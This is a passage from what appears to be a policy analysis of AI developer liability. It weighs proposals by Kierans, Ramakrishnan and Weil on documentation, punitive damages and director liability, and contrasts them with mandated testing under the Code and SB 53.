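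Kierans and colleagues are more hopeful about documentation. They cite research in which judges, lawyers and insurers thought that thorough records of good governance could significantly reduce a nuclear operator's liability. Both claims can be true, because records help a company that found a problem and fixed it but hurt one that found a problem and released the model anyway. A company that doesn't know what a test will show may therefore prefer not to run it.

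Ramakrishnan suggests several ways to change that calculation. Legislators could impose extra damages on a developer that failed to look for or disclose the harm it caused, or that hadn't hired independent investigators. After a catastrophe, they could make directors personally liable if the company had left out a safeguard that a comparable developer used. He doubts that these measures would be enough, because exposure to liability inherently creates perverse incentives, especially at the frontier, where the potential harms are large enough to bankrupt a developer.

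Weil proposes adding punitive damages when a smaller incident shows that a much worse one was possible, in order to deter disasters too large for anyone to pay for. The size of the disasters this could deter depends on how often such incidents occur. If there are 1,000 for every catastrophe, the damages could account for harm up to 1,000 times the largest sum a company can insure, but if there are 10, only ten times that sum. US constitutional law is another obstacle, since the Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. The proposal would also give developers a strong reason to hide the near misses that regulators most need to learn about.

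These objections weigh against relying on lawsuits alone, an approach Ramakrishnan also rejects. Public law can require the tests that liability might otherwise discourage. A developer that must assess a risk, keep the results and let an outside evaluator repeat the work can't protect itself as easily by staying ignorant. The Code already requires most of this from its signatories. SB 53 leaves far more of the testing to the developer's discretion, so the fear of lawsuits is likely to discourage more testing there.
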